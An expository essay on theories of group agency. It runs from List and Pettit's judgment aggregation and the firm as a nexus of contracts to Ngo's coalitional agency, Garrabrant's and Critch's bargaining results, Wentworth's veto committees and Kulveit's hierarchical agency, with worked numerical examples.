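Two courts whose judges hold exactly the views in the table will reach opposite verdicts if one votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion. Someone who asked each judge only whether the defendant was liable would get the first court's verdict wrong. To predict it, one has to know which premises the court has accepted and what follows from them. One predicts an individual reasoner in the same way, and from this List and Pettit infer that the court has judgments of its own.

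The verdict follows from the judges' opinions and the procedure they use. *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) describes this as supervenience, the relation in which one set of facts can't differ without some difference in another. A group's judgment on a proposition supervenes on the members' whole sets of judgments, across many propositions, and generally not on their judgments on that proposition alone.

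Pettit wants a position between two older ones. In the first, associated with Hobbes, groups are real agents, but talk of them is redundant because one could talk about individuals instead. In the second, which Pettit traces to Hegel, a transcendent force animates the members and creates a single centre of agency. Townsend doubts that Pettit's account avoids both the redundancy of the first and the mystery of the second.

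The theorem alone can't establish that a group is an agent, because an agent must also act on its judgments and adjust them as circumstances change. A researcher could survey three strangers about the contract case, apply the premise-based rule in a spreadsheet and get a conclusion that two of them reject, without creating a new agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. A corporation or a church has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, and those procedures survive changes of personnel.

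The argument also assumes that an agent's attitudes must be broadly rational, which is why the court has to resolve the inconsistency in its majority judgments. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects both List and Pettit's conclusion and the preference for a single account in which all agency is rational. If groups can be agents without being rational, the inconsistent majority judgments might be what the group thinks. But a court can't both enforce a contract claim and dismiss it, so an inconsistent group would at least be hard to predict and unable to act on some of its judgments.

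### Members' incentives and the group's power

So far the judges have voted honestly. Suppose Judge 1 cares mainly about the verdict and knows how the others will vote. Under the premise-based procedure, she can get the verdict she prefers by voting that the contract was invalid, although she believes it was valid. The court then finds the contract invalid by two votes to one and the defendant not liable, the same verdict as under the conclusion-based procedure.

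Such voting can also give a group a "belief" that nobody holds. Three school governors all know that the roof leaks, but two of them oppose paying for a new one. If the board must buy a new roof whenever the roof leaks and the money is available, these two may vote that it doesn't leak. The board's official judgment is then false, and we can explain it only by looking at the two governors' aims. This is a serious problem for the claim that the group's own reasoning explains what it does.

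List and Pettit recognise that members may vote strategically, and they treat incentive compatibility as a requirement of good organisational design. *Group agency* discusses two ways to achieve it. One is to take members' preferences as given and look for a procedure under which honesty serves those preferences. For example, judges who care only that the court reaches the verdict they believe is right have no reason to lie when they vote directly on the conclusion. The other is to change what members care about. Judges who want the court to get each premise right have no reason to lie under the premise-based procedure. A court that uses this procedure would therefore benefit from such judges, and legal training and professional esteem may help produce them.

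On the second route, the need to reason coherently is enough to give a group a reason to shape its members' preferences. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), a reply to List and Pettit, also points to influence from the group on its members. It argues that systematic feedback between a group's rationality and how its members are disposed to behave is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious.

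List and Pettit worry about the power this gives groups. They add a requirement of control, that members should decide certain matters that particularly concern them, much as Sen wanted people to decide the colour of their own walls. In their view, groups should not dominate their members, and the members' rights and interests come first. A group that fails to meet these standards can still be an agent. Pettit holds that members must go along with the group intentionally, knowing that they are contributing to what it does, but need not do so voluntarily. Workers who take a job because they would otherwise starve still help to make up the firm.

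This framework can state a firm's wish for more loyal employees. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes, List and Pettit describe a motivation as a pair, an attitude and the object it is held towards. The firm could desire that "our employees want the firm to succeed for its own sake", and a board could adopt this desire by vote, like any other. But the aggregation rule then treats the employees' attitudes as it treats all inputs. If the firm trains its staff for a year, some of them join the board, and the new board votes for more training, the rule gives the right output for each vote but cannot represent that the first decision helped to produce the second.

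### The firm as a nexus of contracts

An influential tradition in economics denies that a firm is an agent. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no special power to command. They compared telling an employee to type one letter rather than file another to telling a grocer to sell you tuna rather than bread. If either refuses, you can stop dealing with them. In their account, firms exist because people produce more as a team, but each person's contribution is hard to measure. Someone therefore monitors the others and keeps what is left after paying them.

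Michael Jensen and William Meckling generalised this in 1976. They described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus", or connecting point, for contracts among individuals. These contracts bring the individuals' conflicting objectives into equilibrium, so the firm behaves like a market. Few people ascribe motives to the wheat market, and Jensen and Meckling considered it just as mistaken to ascribe them to a firm.

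The approach explains things that the single-agent picture misses. Suppose a woman owns and runs a company and wants a luxurious office that would cost the company 100,000 and be worth 70,000 to her. While she owns the whole company, she bears the full cost, so she doesn't buy it. If she sells 40% of the shares, her part of the cost falls to 60,000, and she buys the office. The other shareholders lose 40,000, and buyers who foresee this will pay less for the shares. The company's goal of making a profit didn't change, so only her interests and the contracts around her can explain the purchase.

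However, the theory has to treat the firm as more than a point where contracts meet, because employees and suppliers mostly sign contracts with the firm rather than with one another. The firm owes the wages, and still owes them after every manager who signed the contracts has left.

### Individuals who intend to act together

Some philosophers reject group agents without relying on contracts. Kirk Ludwig analyses what groups do in terms of what each individual intends. On his account, as described in *How to be minimalist about shared agency* (Salomone-Sehr, 2023), two people share an intention to jump together if each intends that they both jump at the same time in accordance with a shared plan. They carry it out when each carries out their own intention, so no third agent is needed. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) also opposes List and Pettit's realism.

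Salomone-Sehr objects that two people might form these intentions at random, without any coordination, in which case it seems odd to say that they are acting together. Salomone-Sehr also describes a ballet company that acts together without having an intention of its own. An authoritarian choreographer designs every move, and each dancer intends only to perform their own part. Only the choreographer intends to stage the whole ballet, and there is no point in ascribing that intention to the company as well, so successful coordination is poor evidence of a group mind.

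List and Pettit can accept most of this. The strangers on the beach fit Ludwig's account well, and Pettit agrees that they are not a group agent. The workers who bought the electrocution guard are harder for Ludwig to explain, since none of them thought they should buy it. An individualist can reply that each worker intended to follow the premise-based procedure, whatever its result. That describes the workers fairly and explains the purchase without a group mind.

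List and Pettit answer that even a complete account of the individuals can obscure the pattern in the group's behaviour. If all three workers retire and their successors keep the company's commitments, an observer who knows those commitments can still predict much of what the company will do. An observer with only a file on each of the old workers must start again. The same answer applies to the nexus of contracts, since a set of contracts may also be organised so that the whole forms judgments and acts on them. But an observer who knew only the company's commitments would not have predicted the luxurious office. Predicting that requires knowing what the person running the company wants and how much of the cost she can pass on to others.

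## The group as a coalition of bargaining members

Two parties that form a coalition government agree on a joint programme, but each keeps its own aims and can bring the government down. Predicting what the government will do requires knowing both the programme and what each party would gain by leaving. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks intelligent agents in general resemble such coalitions. His theory, coalitional agency, describes an agent as a set of members that cooperate and compete, and each member as a smaller coalition of the same kind.

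Ngo presented the idea in *Coalitional agency* (2024) to explain how goals change when an agent learns. A medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven might conclude that souls don't exist. He can then drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. Ngo treats goals as members that try to preserve themselves and bargain with a general aim of making the agent's goals more systematic. Some members keep their influence because they secured it early, as childhood goals continue to affect an adult. Ngo sees the same pattern in companies and countries. The United States began as a coalition of states and has been balancing the states' rights against the benefits of central power ever since. A reader of the essay added the examples of the Persian and Roman empires, which respected the religions and customs of their subject communities, at least those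 that surrendered.

If every agent consists of agents, the division has to end somewhere. Ngo says it ends with members whose tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, require almost no planning. A critic pointed out that a basic chess program uses only one search procedure and one fixed formula for scoring positions, so an agent needn't have members at all. This rules out coalitional agency as a definition of agency. Ngo's more defensible claim is that agents that must form new concepts to handle many kinds of problem will turn out to be coalitions. Firms and states do have members, and for them the question is how much of their behaviour is explained by bargaining among those members.

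### Dividing ten cakes

According to Harsanyi's theorem, members who maximise expected utility should form a group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. In March 2025 Ngo argued that this gives them too few options. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last, and they have ten cakes to divide. If Alice gets *a* cakes, the group's utility is

U = w_A × *a* + w_B × (10 − *a*)

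The group gives all ten cakes to whichever of Alice and Bob has the larger weight, an arrangement the other would refuse. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, so a small extra can decide the outcome. For example, if the baker adds a free biscuit on condition that Alice gets all the cakes, the group gives them all to her. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the ten cakes, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo argues that these problems arise because nothing in the merged agent protects Alice's and Bob's interests separately. They might want it to care about fairness between them, but a weighted sum can include only the utilities they started with.

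Some commenters thought that Ngo had underrated the weighted sum. One replied that people who value every cake equally should accept a risk of getting none in return for a higher average. Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 to spend, and a cake costs 1 for whoever lives nearer the baker and 2 for the other. They don't yet know who will be nearer, and the chances are equal. If they always buy equal numbers, each gets 4 cakes. With equal weights, they spend everything on the nearer person, who gets 12, so each can expect 6 on average. If each extra cake is worth less than the last, equal weights lead to sharing instead. For example, if utility is the square root of the number of cakes, splitting ten cakes evenly gives a total utility of 2 × √5, or about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person gives about 3.2.

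Another commenter argued that every efficient merger ends in a weighted sum. A deal is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other deal would give one member more without giving another less. Because Alice and Bob can randomise between any two deals, they can reach every pair of expected utilities on the straight line between them. The set of reachable pairs is therefore convex, and each point on its outer edge is the best one for some choice of weights. If Alice and Bob choose an efficient deal, they act as if they had picked weights and maximised the weighted sum of their utilities. On a flat stretch of the edge, as with the ten cakes, they may need to toss a coin to decide which utility maximiser to become.

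Ngo agreed with the first commenter about ideal bargainers, but replied that the deal fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Members can lie to get a larger weight, for instance by exaggerating how hard it is to supply them with cake. Once the baker has opened next to Bob, Alice knows she will get nothing and has a strong reason to renege. Outsiders can also interfere: if a friend of Alice's offers the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, the group may spend Bob's money on pies for Alice.

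The commenters are right that members can do no better than agree on weights if they know one another's utilities and a court will enforce their contract. Few real groups meet these conditions. Members may be tempted to break an agreement on weights, but anyone who loses a vote or a coin toss faces the same temptation. In 2024 Ngo left open what would make agreements between members binding. For a single person, he tentatively suggested that someone who breaks their past self's commitments can hardly expect their future self to keep the ones they make now.

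### A promise about where to live

The independence axiom prevents an expected-utility maximiser from valuing a coin toss for its fairness. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers B to A, then for any third option C it must also prefer "C with probability *p*, otherwise B" to "C with probability *p*, otherwise A". Since C is equally likely in both lotteries, it should make no difference. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group obeys this axiom. Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on the theory of agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that groups can have good reason to break it.

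His example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta. Bob prefers Boston, and his preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go there if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because Bob gets his way in most of the possible futures and it seems fair that Alice should get hers in the rest. The possibility of California has reversed their ranking of the other two cities. Suppose their utilities are:

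| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

In its simplest form, Garrabrant's rule multiplies Alice's expected utility by Bob's. Boston scores 2 × 4 = 8 and Atlanta scores 4 × 1 = 4, so the rule favours Boston. Including the 80% chance of California reverses the ranking. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, for a product of 17.6. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, for a product of about 19.7. An equally weighted sum would favour Boston in both cases, by 6 to 5 without the chance of California and by 10.8 to 10.6 with it.

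Multiplying utilities also favours sharing between the cake-lovers. Giving all ten cakes to one of them scores 10 × 0 = 0, while an even split or a fair coin toss for all ten scores 5 × 5 = 25. John Nash proposed the same product for bargaining in 1950, measuring each person's utility relative to what they would get without a deal.

Breaking the axiom seems to leave the couple open to exploitation. Suppose the job falls through and someone offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they ranked the two cities again at that point, they would pay to abandon their plan. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they stick to the policy they chose when California was still possible.

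Critics also suggested that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant grants that a couple who can make such payments freely should maximise a sum, but he assumes that they can't for so large a decision. Another suggestion was to count "Atlanta after Bob missed his chance" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", in which case the couple never broke the axiom. But anyone who redefines outcomes this freely can excuse any reversal, which leaves the axiom with little content. A more serious problem is that if Bob fails to get the job, he has to live in Atlanta to honour a bargain from which he gained nothing, and Garrabrant's rule gives him no new reason to keep his word.

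### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo concludes that members should bargain over procedures for making decisions, because a procedure also covers situations that nobody foresaw. He wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, so that members needn't rely on one another's honesty. One example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake into 60% and 40%, Bob takes the larger piece, so she does best by cutting it evenly. Members could also each take charge of one kind of decision, or vote whenever there are only two options.

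A group run by a mix of separate procedures may have no beliefs or goals that help predict its behavior. If the finance department decides on loans and the head of sales picks the products, there may be no clear answer to what the firm wants. Ngo therefore looks for procedures whose results can serve as the group's beliefs and goals.

For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Members trade contracts that pay 1 if, say, demand rises next year. If the price is 0.60 and the head of sales puts the chance at 70%, she expects to gain 0.10 on each contract, so she buys and the price goes up. The price can then serve as the firm's probability. Traders can also profit by removing contradictions. If "demand will rise" costs 0.60 and "demand will not rise" costs 0.50, a member can sell one of each for 1.10, pay out 1 whatever happens and keep 0.10. However, this only works for claims that some event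 will settle. The three judges couldn't have bet on whether the contract was valid, because the winner could only have been decided by another judgment.

Markets work less well for choosing actions than for making predictions. A member who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by predicting any part of it, but a member who wants to carry it out needs control of every part. For actions, Ngo borrows an auction designed for agents with limited computing power, from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). The bidders in that paper are hypotheses about how to act, but they could also be a firm's departments. In each round, every bidder recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. Its bid is the promised reward or its total wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder, and that bidder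 pays its bid and receives the resulting reward.

Suppose marketing has 0.9 and promises 0.8, while production promises 0.6 and has more than enough to cover it. Marketing wins and pays 0.8, but its campaign yields only 0.3, which leaves it with 0.4. If it promises 0.8 again, it can bid only 0.4, so production wins.

Every bidder also gets a small allowance, so that one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent run in this way meets their standard of rationality. First, the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, it keeps rejecting a bidder's higher promises only if the rewards from testing that bidder's advice fall short of those promises by an ever-growing total. Such an agent can learn what a gamble is worth even when it can't do the relevant mathematics. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a sure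 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π, with a different digit each time. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the 0.6, whereas standard decision theory would require it to calculate the digit first.

The guarantees apply to the long run, not to any single decision. The auction also discourages bidders from offering more than they expect to earn, but not from offering less. If marketing expects 0.8 and knows that production will bid 0.6, it does best to bid 0.61. Making the winner pay only the second-highest bid would remove this incentive, at least in a single round, and Oesterheld and colleagues say their approach would also work with that rule.

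A bigger limitation for a theory of coalitions is that all the bidders compete to produce the same reward. The auction may show that marketing earns the firm more than production does, but it can't determine whether the firm should care about money or about the river behind the factory. No event will settle that question, so Ngo proposes voting on values, and favours the random ballot that underlies Newberry and Ord's parliament. One drawback he notes is that members who can bargain gain by starting from extreme positions. Farmers who would happily irrigate for most of the year could begin by demanding the whole river, so that the anglers have to offer them more.

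Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination, with market prices as the group's beliefs and the results of votes as its goals. He describes the work as vague and tentative, and nobody has proved the hypothesis. A proof would seem to need further assumptions, because rationality in the sense used by Oesterheld and colleagues doesn't determine which bargain two parties will reach. When two agents that are rational in this sense play a game against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

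### Staking influence on predictions

Ngo finds some support for the hypothesis in a theorem about members who disagree on the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, such as a couple with a household robot or two nations that share a powerful AI system.

In his example, Alice and Bob's robot will find a cake and either halve it or give it all to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

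A sum with fixed weights can't produce the plan. With equal weights, halving the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, whatever colour the robot sees. Critch shows that any other fixed weights also leave at least one of them expecting less than 27. An efficient plan must multiply each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to what the robot observes. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the robot sees red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 and halving it scores 10, so she gets it all. After a second observation to which they had assigned the same probabilities, Alice's weight would be 81 times Bob's.

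When members share the same beliefs, they assign the same probabilities to every observation, so their relative weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. The commenter's argument that efficient mergers lead to a weighted sum therefore holds only if members share beliefs or the weights can change. Ngo reads the theorem as evidence that bargaining members would tend to set up something like a prediction market, in which members gain or lose influence depending on how well they forecast.

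The bet has the same flaw as the duel in which both men expected to win. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but only one of them will get the cake, so their plan is certain to produce a total of 30, whereas halving the cake would have produced 40. Critch assumes that they know each other's views and won't revise their own any further in response. He concedes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. The theorem holds as a prediction of what stubborn people would sign, but it is much weaker as advice, since it can reduce Bob's say in everything the robot does to almost nothing because he was wrong about a camera.

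Efficiency also doesn't determine which deal the members should make, since a robot that served only Alice would be efficient too. Bob would reject that deal if he could do better without one, so the outcome depends heavily on each side's alternatives. Critch points out that both sides have an incentive to exaggerate theirs.

### A committee of vetoes

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, came to coalitions through financial markets. Economists generally deny that a market maximises a utility function, even when it looks rational because nobody can make easy money in it. Wentworth's explanation was that trading changes who is rich, which can't be seen from prices. Two markets with identical prices today may react differently tomorrow because different traders hold the wealth. The traders won't spontaneously hand their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference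 between distributions and keeps the one it has.

Wentworth compared this to a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, so it doesn't rank the two. Unlike Condorcet's majority, it will never pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycle.

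One reader worried that the model fits too many cases. It fits a single person who is reluctant to swap pizzas as well as it fits a committee, so the fact that a committee can represent someone's preferences is poor evidence that there are agents inside them.

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew part of the argument after a colleague persuaded him that such committees pass up gains. In the new example, David and John share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it for one with another topping.

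| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John's utility | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't go from mushroom to pepperoni via anchovy. Before the offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David the second. One of these concessions may matter more than the other, so they let chance decide whether each takes effect, and set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only difference is that they sometimes have pepperoni where they would have had mushroom. If this happens 10% of the time, each gains 0.1 in expected utility.

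If both vetoes are removed, the pair has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. A committee can sign a similar contract whenever it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. A committee that signs every worthwhile contract of this kind therefore becomes a single utility maximiser.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents this argument as a sketch and lists several gaps. The argument assumes that David and John expect the same offers. If they don't, they may find no probabilities that suit them both, although bets or insurance might help. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. And the contract has to hold even when John sees that they are about to trade a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one.

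The argument can be tested against real markets. If traders are missing contracts that would benefit all of them, someone could earn a fee by arranging those contracts. If real markets still lack a single utility function, that would be some evidence that the contracts are too costly to write or enforce, which fits Ngo's worries about lying and reneging.

A critic of Ngo drew a similar conclusion from the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some keep it afloat, and others sting or digest. They work together so closely that an observer can predict the colony as one animal without considering its members. The critic expected the members of successful coalitions to become parts of a machine in the same way, and suggested that bargaining members might choose a leader at random. Ngo replied that this would waste most of the gains from compromise,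 and that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to lose out to those that don't. He conceded that coalitions and single maximisers would behave alike if planning were perfect. When planning is imperfect, he argued, a group benefits from a member who can't find a flaw in the reasoning behind a clever plan but knows from experience that such plans fail. Forcing everyone's views into a single scheme tends to lose that kind of knowledge.

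### Weak members and side deals

In a market, traders set prices, which in turn make them richer or poorer. Kulveit's group finds this two-way model too narrow. One concern Kulveit described to Filan is that members with less computing power can lose out to the rest.

Filan observed that the auction for control of actions includes a kind of welfare, since the allowance lets even a bidder that has failed a million times try again. But the payments can be very small. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the bidder in place *i* on the list receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. One unit of wealth is enough to make any bid, but from the allowance alone, the third bidder needs about 4,500 rounds to collect that much, and the fifth needs about 40 billion. Other schedules are possible, but the average total paid per round must shrink towards zero, because the proof uses this to stop the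 agent from overestimating its rewards. The allowance ensures that every idea eventually gets another trial, but it does not protect a weak member's interests and was not designed to do so.

Kulveit also worries that members can make deals outside the market. Marketing, which expects its campaign to earn 0.8, might pay production 0.2 to stay out of the auction and then win with a bid of 0.1. Marketing keeps 0.5, production gets 0.2 for doing nothing, and the firm's official estimate of the campaign is 0.1 instead of the 0.8 marketing expects. People in real groups also advise one another, as Filan noted, and may form smaller groups within the larger one. Finally, a market influences its traders mainly by changing their budgets, whereas a firm that trains its employees to be loyal changes what they want.

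## The group as an agent with goals about its own members

Members bargain to advance aims they already have. A group can also try to change its members' aims, as the cult does with the recruit who wants to study medicine. Kulveit wants a theory in which such a group is an agent in exactly the same sense as the people it is trying to change.

Nobody has such a theory yet. Kulveit has set out what it would have to do, argued that existing models can't do it, and suggested some mathematics to start from. In the dialogue with Claude, Kulveit gives three requirements:

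- The theory must use the same type of mathematical object at every layer. If an employee is a set of beliefs and goals, the company must be one too, so that a theorist can move up to an industry or down to a department and keep the same equations. A theory like this is scale-free, and it doesn't single out individual humans as the only real agents.
- It must be expressive enough for real situations, such as conflicts between layers and groups that gain agency at their members' expense. A company should be able to hold beliefs that its employees don't share, and to have goals about those employees.
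- Its objects must represent intentions, which means beliefs and goals as well as actions.

Meeting all three requirements is harder than meeting some of them. For example, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames allow different boundaries between an agent and its environment, but Kulveit finds them better suited to modelling actions than beliefs or goals.

### The argument from cults

Suppose the recruit starts with a utility of 1 for studying medicine and 0.1 for handing out the cult's leaflets. The cult's utilities are 0 for medicine and 1 for leaflets, so she and the cult want different things. A year later, her utilities are also 0 and 1, and if you ask her, she approves of what she is doing. Any aggregation rule would now favour the leaflets, and the members would have nothing to bargain about, so the cult is close to a perfect group by these measures.

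Yet something seems to have gone wrong. Kulveit told Filan that it sometimes makes sense to model such people as "slightly more robotic humans" who carry out a strategy that benefits the group. In this view, some agency has moved from the members to the group. The members and the group now want the same thing, so the harm can't be a conflict between their goals. The cult is also hard to describe as an outsider exploiting its members, because it consists of them.

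Another woman has always wanted to hand out soup and joins a charity to do it. Her preferences match the charity's just as well as the recruit's match her group's. A model that contains only current preferences gives the same result for both women, although they got their preferences in very different ways.

If we judged the cult by the recruit's old preferences instead, we would also have to say that a university harmed a medical student who discovered music there and switched subjects. People's preferences change all the time, often for good reasons, so a theory would have to separate acceptable ways of changing them from unacceptable ones.

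The argument is weakest where it claims that the recruit has lost agency. That claim rests on an intuition about how she looks from outside, and she would deny it. A concert pianist who practises eight hours a day is also single-minded and predictable. Filan pointed out that many people want to be part of something, which may be why religion is so popular. Kulveit agreed that groups can give their members more agency, as a well-functioning family does, and left open how to measure this. The argument therefore gives a good reason not to rely on current preferences when looking for this kind of harm, but it can't show which groups cause it.

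In a later essay, *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores*, Kulveit borrows terms from biology. A group can be anywhere between a mutualist, whose members benefit while keeping or increasing their agency, and a parasite that only harms them. Many cases lie in between, because a parasite can help its host in some ways and still be bad for it overall. Kulveit calls the far end of the scale possession, where another process has hijacked an agent's thinking so thoroughly that the agent is better modelled as a tool. Cult members become tools of the group in this sense. The scale depends on how a member's agency changes over time, which is better than comparing preferences at one moment. But the essay defines its terms in words and gives no way to calculate where a group falls on the scale.

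### What votes and parliaments leave out

Kulveit's view departs from the voting and parliamentary models in three ways. One is that those models produce something other than an agent. When the bakery's partners vote, they get a decision to open on Sundays, which has no beliefs or goals and so can't join a traders' association and vote there. Similarly, bargaining members may end up with a contract, which isn't an agent either.

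This objection is weaker against Harsanyi's theorem, which combines the members' utility functions into another utility function, so a family's weighted sum could be one of the inputs to a village's. List and Pettit's groups also have judgments of the same kind as their members'. Some existing theories therefore come fairly close to using one type of object at every layer, at least when an agent's goals and judgments are treated separately.

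The other two departures apply much more widely, because in all these models influence runs only upward and the members' preferences are taken as given. On the river council, for example, the farmers' 60 delegates accepted a compromise worth 0.8 to them because they could expect only 0.6 from a lottery. Suppose the council runs a training course, after which 30 of the anglers' 40 delegates want year-round irrigation. The farmers' side then has 90 delegates and can expect 0.9 from the lottery, so it no longer has a reason to accept the compromise.

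If we run the model again after the course, the 30 converts count as people who are getting what they want. The model can't represent the course as something the council did to them, or the council's reasons for doing it. We could add the course as an option for the delegates to vote on, but we would still have to decide whether to judge the results by their preferences before or after the course.

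Kulveit sees something like this in individual minds. As people grow older, they may come to see some of their childhood preferences as foolish and suppress them, so that these preferences are no longer part of the "ruling coalition". A model of the mind as a parliament with a fixed list of delegations can describe how a person weighs their present desires, but not how they came to suppress an earlier one.

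### The comparison with game theory

Kulveit compares the current study of hierarchical agency with the study of conflict before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others put it into mathematical form. People already knew a lot about conflict, but the knowledge was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics. Kulveit suspects that most people then would have thought cooperation and betrayal too fuzzy for mathematics. Kulveit also gives the example of information, a vague idea that Claude Shannon's theory made exact.

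Such a theory can give informal claims a precise meaning. For example, two supermarkets each decide whether to cut prices. If neither does, each earns 5. If both do, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 7 and the other earns 1. Each supermarket earns more by cutting prices whatever its rival does (7 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 1), yet both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. The same payoffs can describe two countries in an arms race, and they make precise the claim that "they would both gain from an agreement, and each would be tempted to break it". Nobody can yet write a comparable payoff table for "this group is turning its followers into cultists", an example from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement.

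The comparison with game theory shows what success might look like, but it is poor evidence that success is possible. Supermarkets and countries turned out to face situations with the same structure, but cults, firms and families may have less in common. Kulveit calls the project "a bit of a moonshot" and notes that inventing game theory took some of the best mathematicians of the last century.

Kulveit hopes a theory could define a group's kindness to its parts. Kulveit's example is a person who wants to reduce the risks from AI but also likes good tea and time with a partner. One of these desires could take over and suppress the others, as in a dictatorship. Kulveit would rather have them "trust the whole", so that each desire, considered as an agent, is better off for being part of the person.

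This is hard to turn into a formula. Suppose someone wants to paint but never has time. They could free up their Sundays or train themselves to stop wanting to paint. Both would leave them with no frustrated desire, so a formula based only on whether desires are satisfied would rate the two equally. Most people would call only the first option kind, at least if the wish to paint was harmless.

A definition would also have to distinguish a group that is kind to its members from one that treats them well because it needs them. Kulveit suspects that many groups are of the second kind. A state that depends on its citizens' work has to bargain with them, whereas a state that gets its income from diamonds or oil can ignore them. Filan objected that Norway has plenty of oil and Australia has enormous mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit replied that good institutions may protect a country if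 they come before the wealth, and that the claim is about what happens on average. Neither cited data, so the argument is only suggestive, but it explains why Kulveit wants a definition that would still apply to people whose work a group no longer needs. Kulveit worries that firms and states will gradually move their thinking from humans to AI systems and lose their present reasons for treating people well.

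### Goals as beliefs that don't change

Kulveit favours active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, as a starting point for the mathematics. It starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and mainly processes the errors. Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists now find this fairly uncontroversial. The more controversial idea is that action works the same way. Suppose a woman predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but her hand is empty. She can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup.

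In this theory, a goal is a belief that the agent doesn't revise. If your body gets too cold, your brain can't revise its belief that you are warm, so you have to act to make it true. People form many other expectations based on such beliefs. For example, someone who expects to wear a jacket outdoors will pick one up on the way out.

Fixed beliefs can serve as a utility function. Ngo points out that an active inference agent maximises expected utility if we treat the logarithm of an outcome's probability under these beliefs as its utility, and ignore the value of gathering information. Suppose an agent has a fixed belief that it will be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. The utilities of being warm and cold are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.1 and −2.3. If the agent takes a jacket, it has a 95% chance of being warm, and its expected utility is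 about −0.2. Without the jacket, the chance is 50% and the expected utility is about −1.2, so the agent takes it.

Active inference attracts Kulveit because it tries to express everything as roughly one type of thing, a belief. A firm's desire for more loyal employees could then be written as a fixed belief that they are loyal. If a survey shows that a third of them are planning to leave, the firm keeps the belief and raises pay or runs training courses until the surveys look better. An employee's wish for a pay rise would have the same form, so both layers could have goals about each other.

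However, survey results can improve for the wrong reasons. Filan raised a similar problem about the cup of tea. Someone who predicts that they will see their hand holding a cup could satisfy the prediction by looking at a photograph of it. Kulveit answered that a still picture wouldn't fool a brain with a good model of the world, but a better illusion does. In one experiment, the experimenter hides a person's hand, puts a rubber hand in view, and touches both at the same time. People start to treat the rubber hand as their own, and react if somebody attacks it with a knife.

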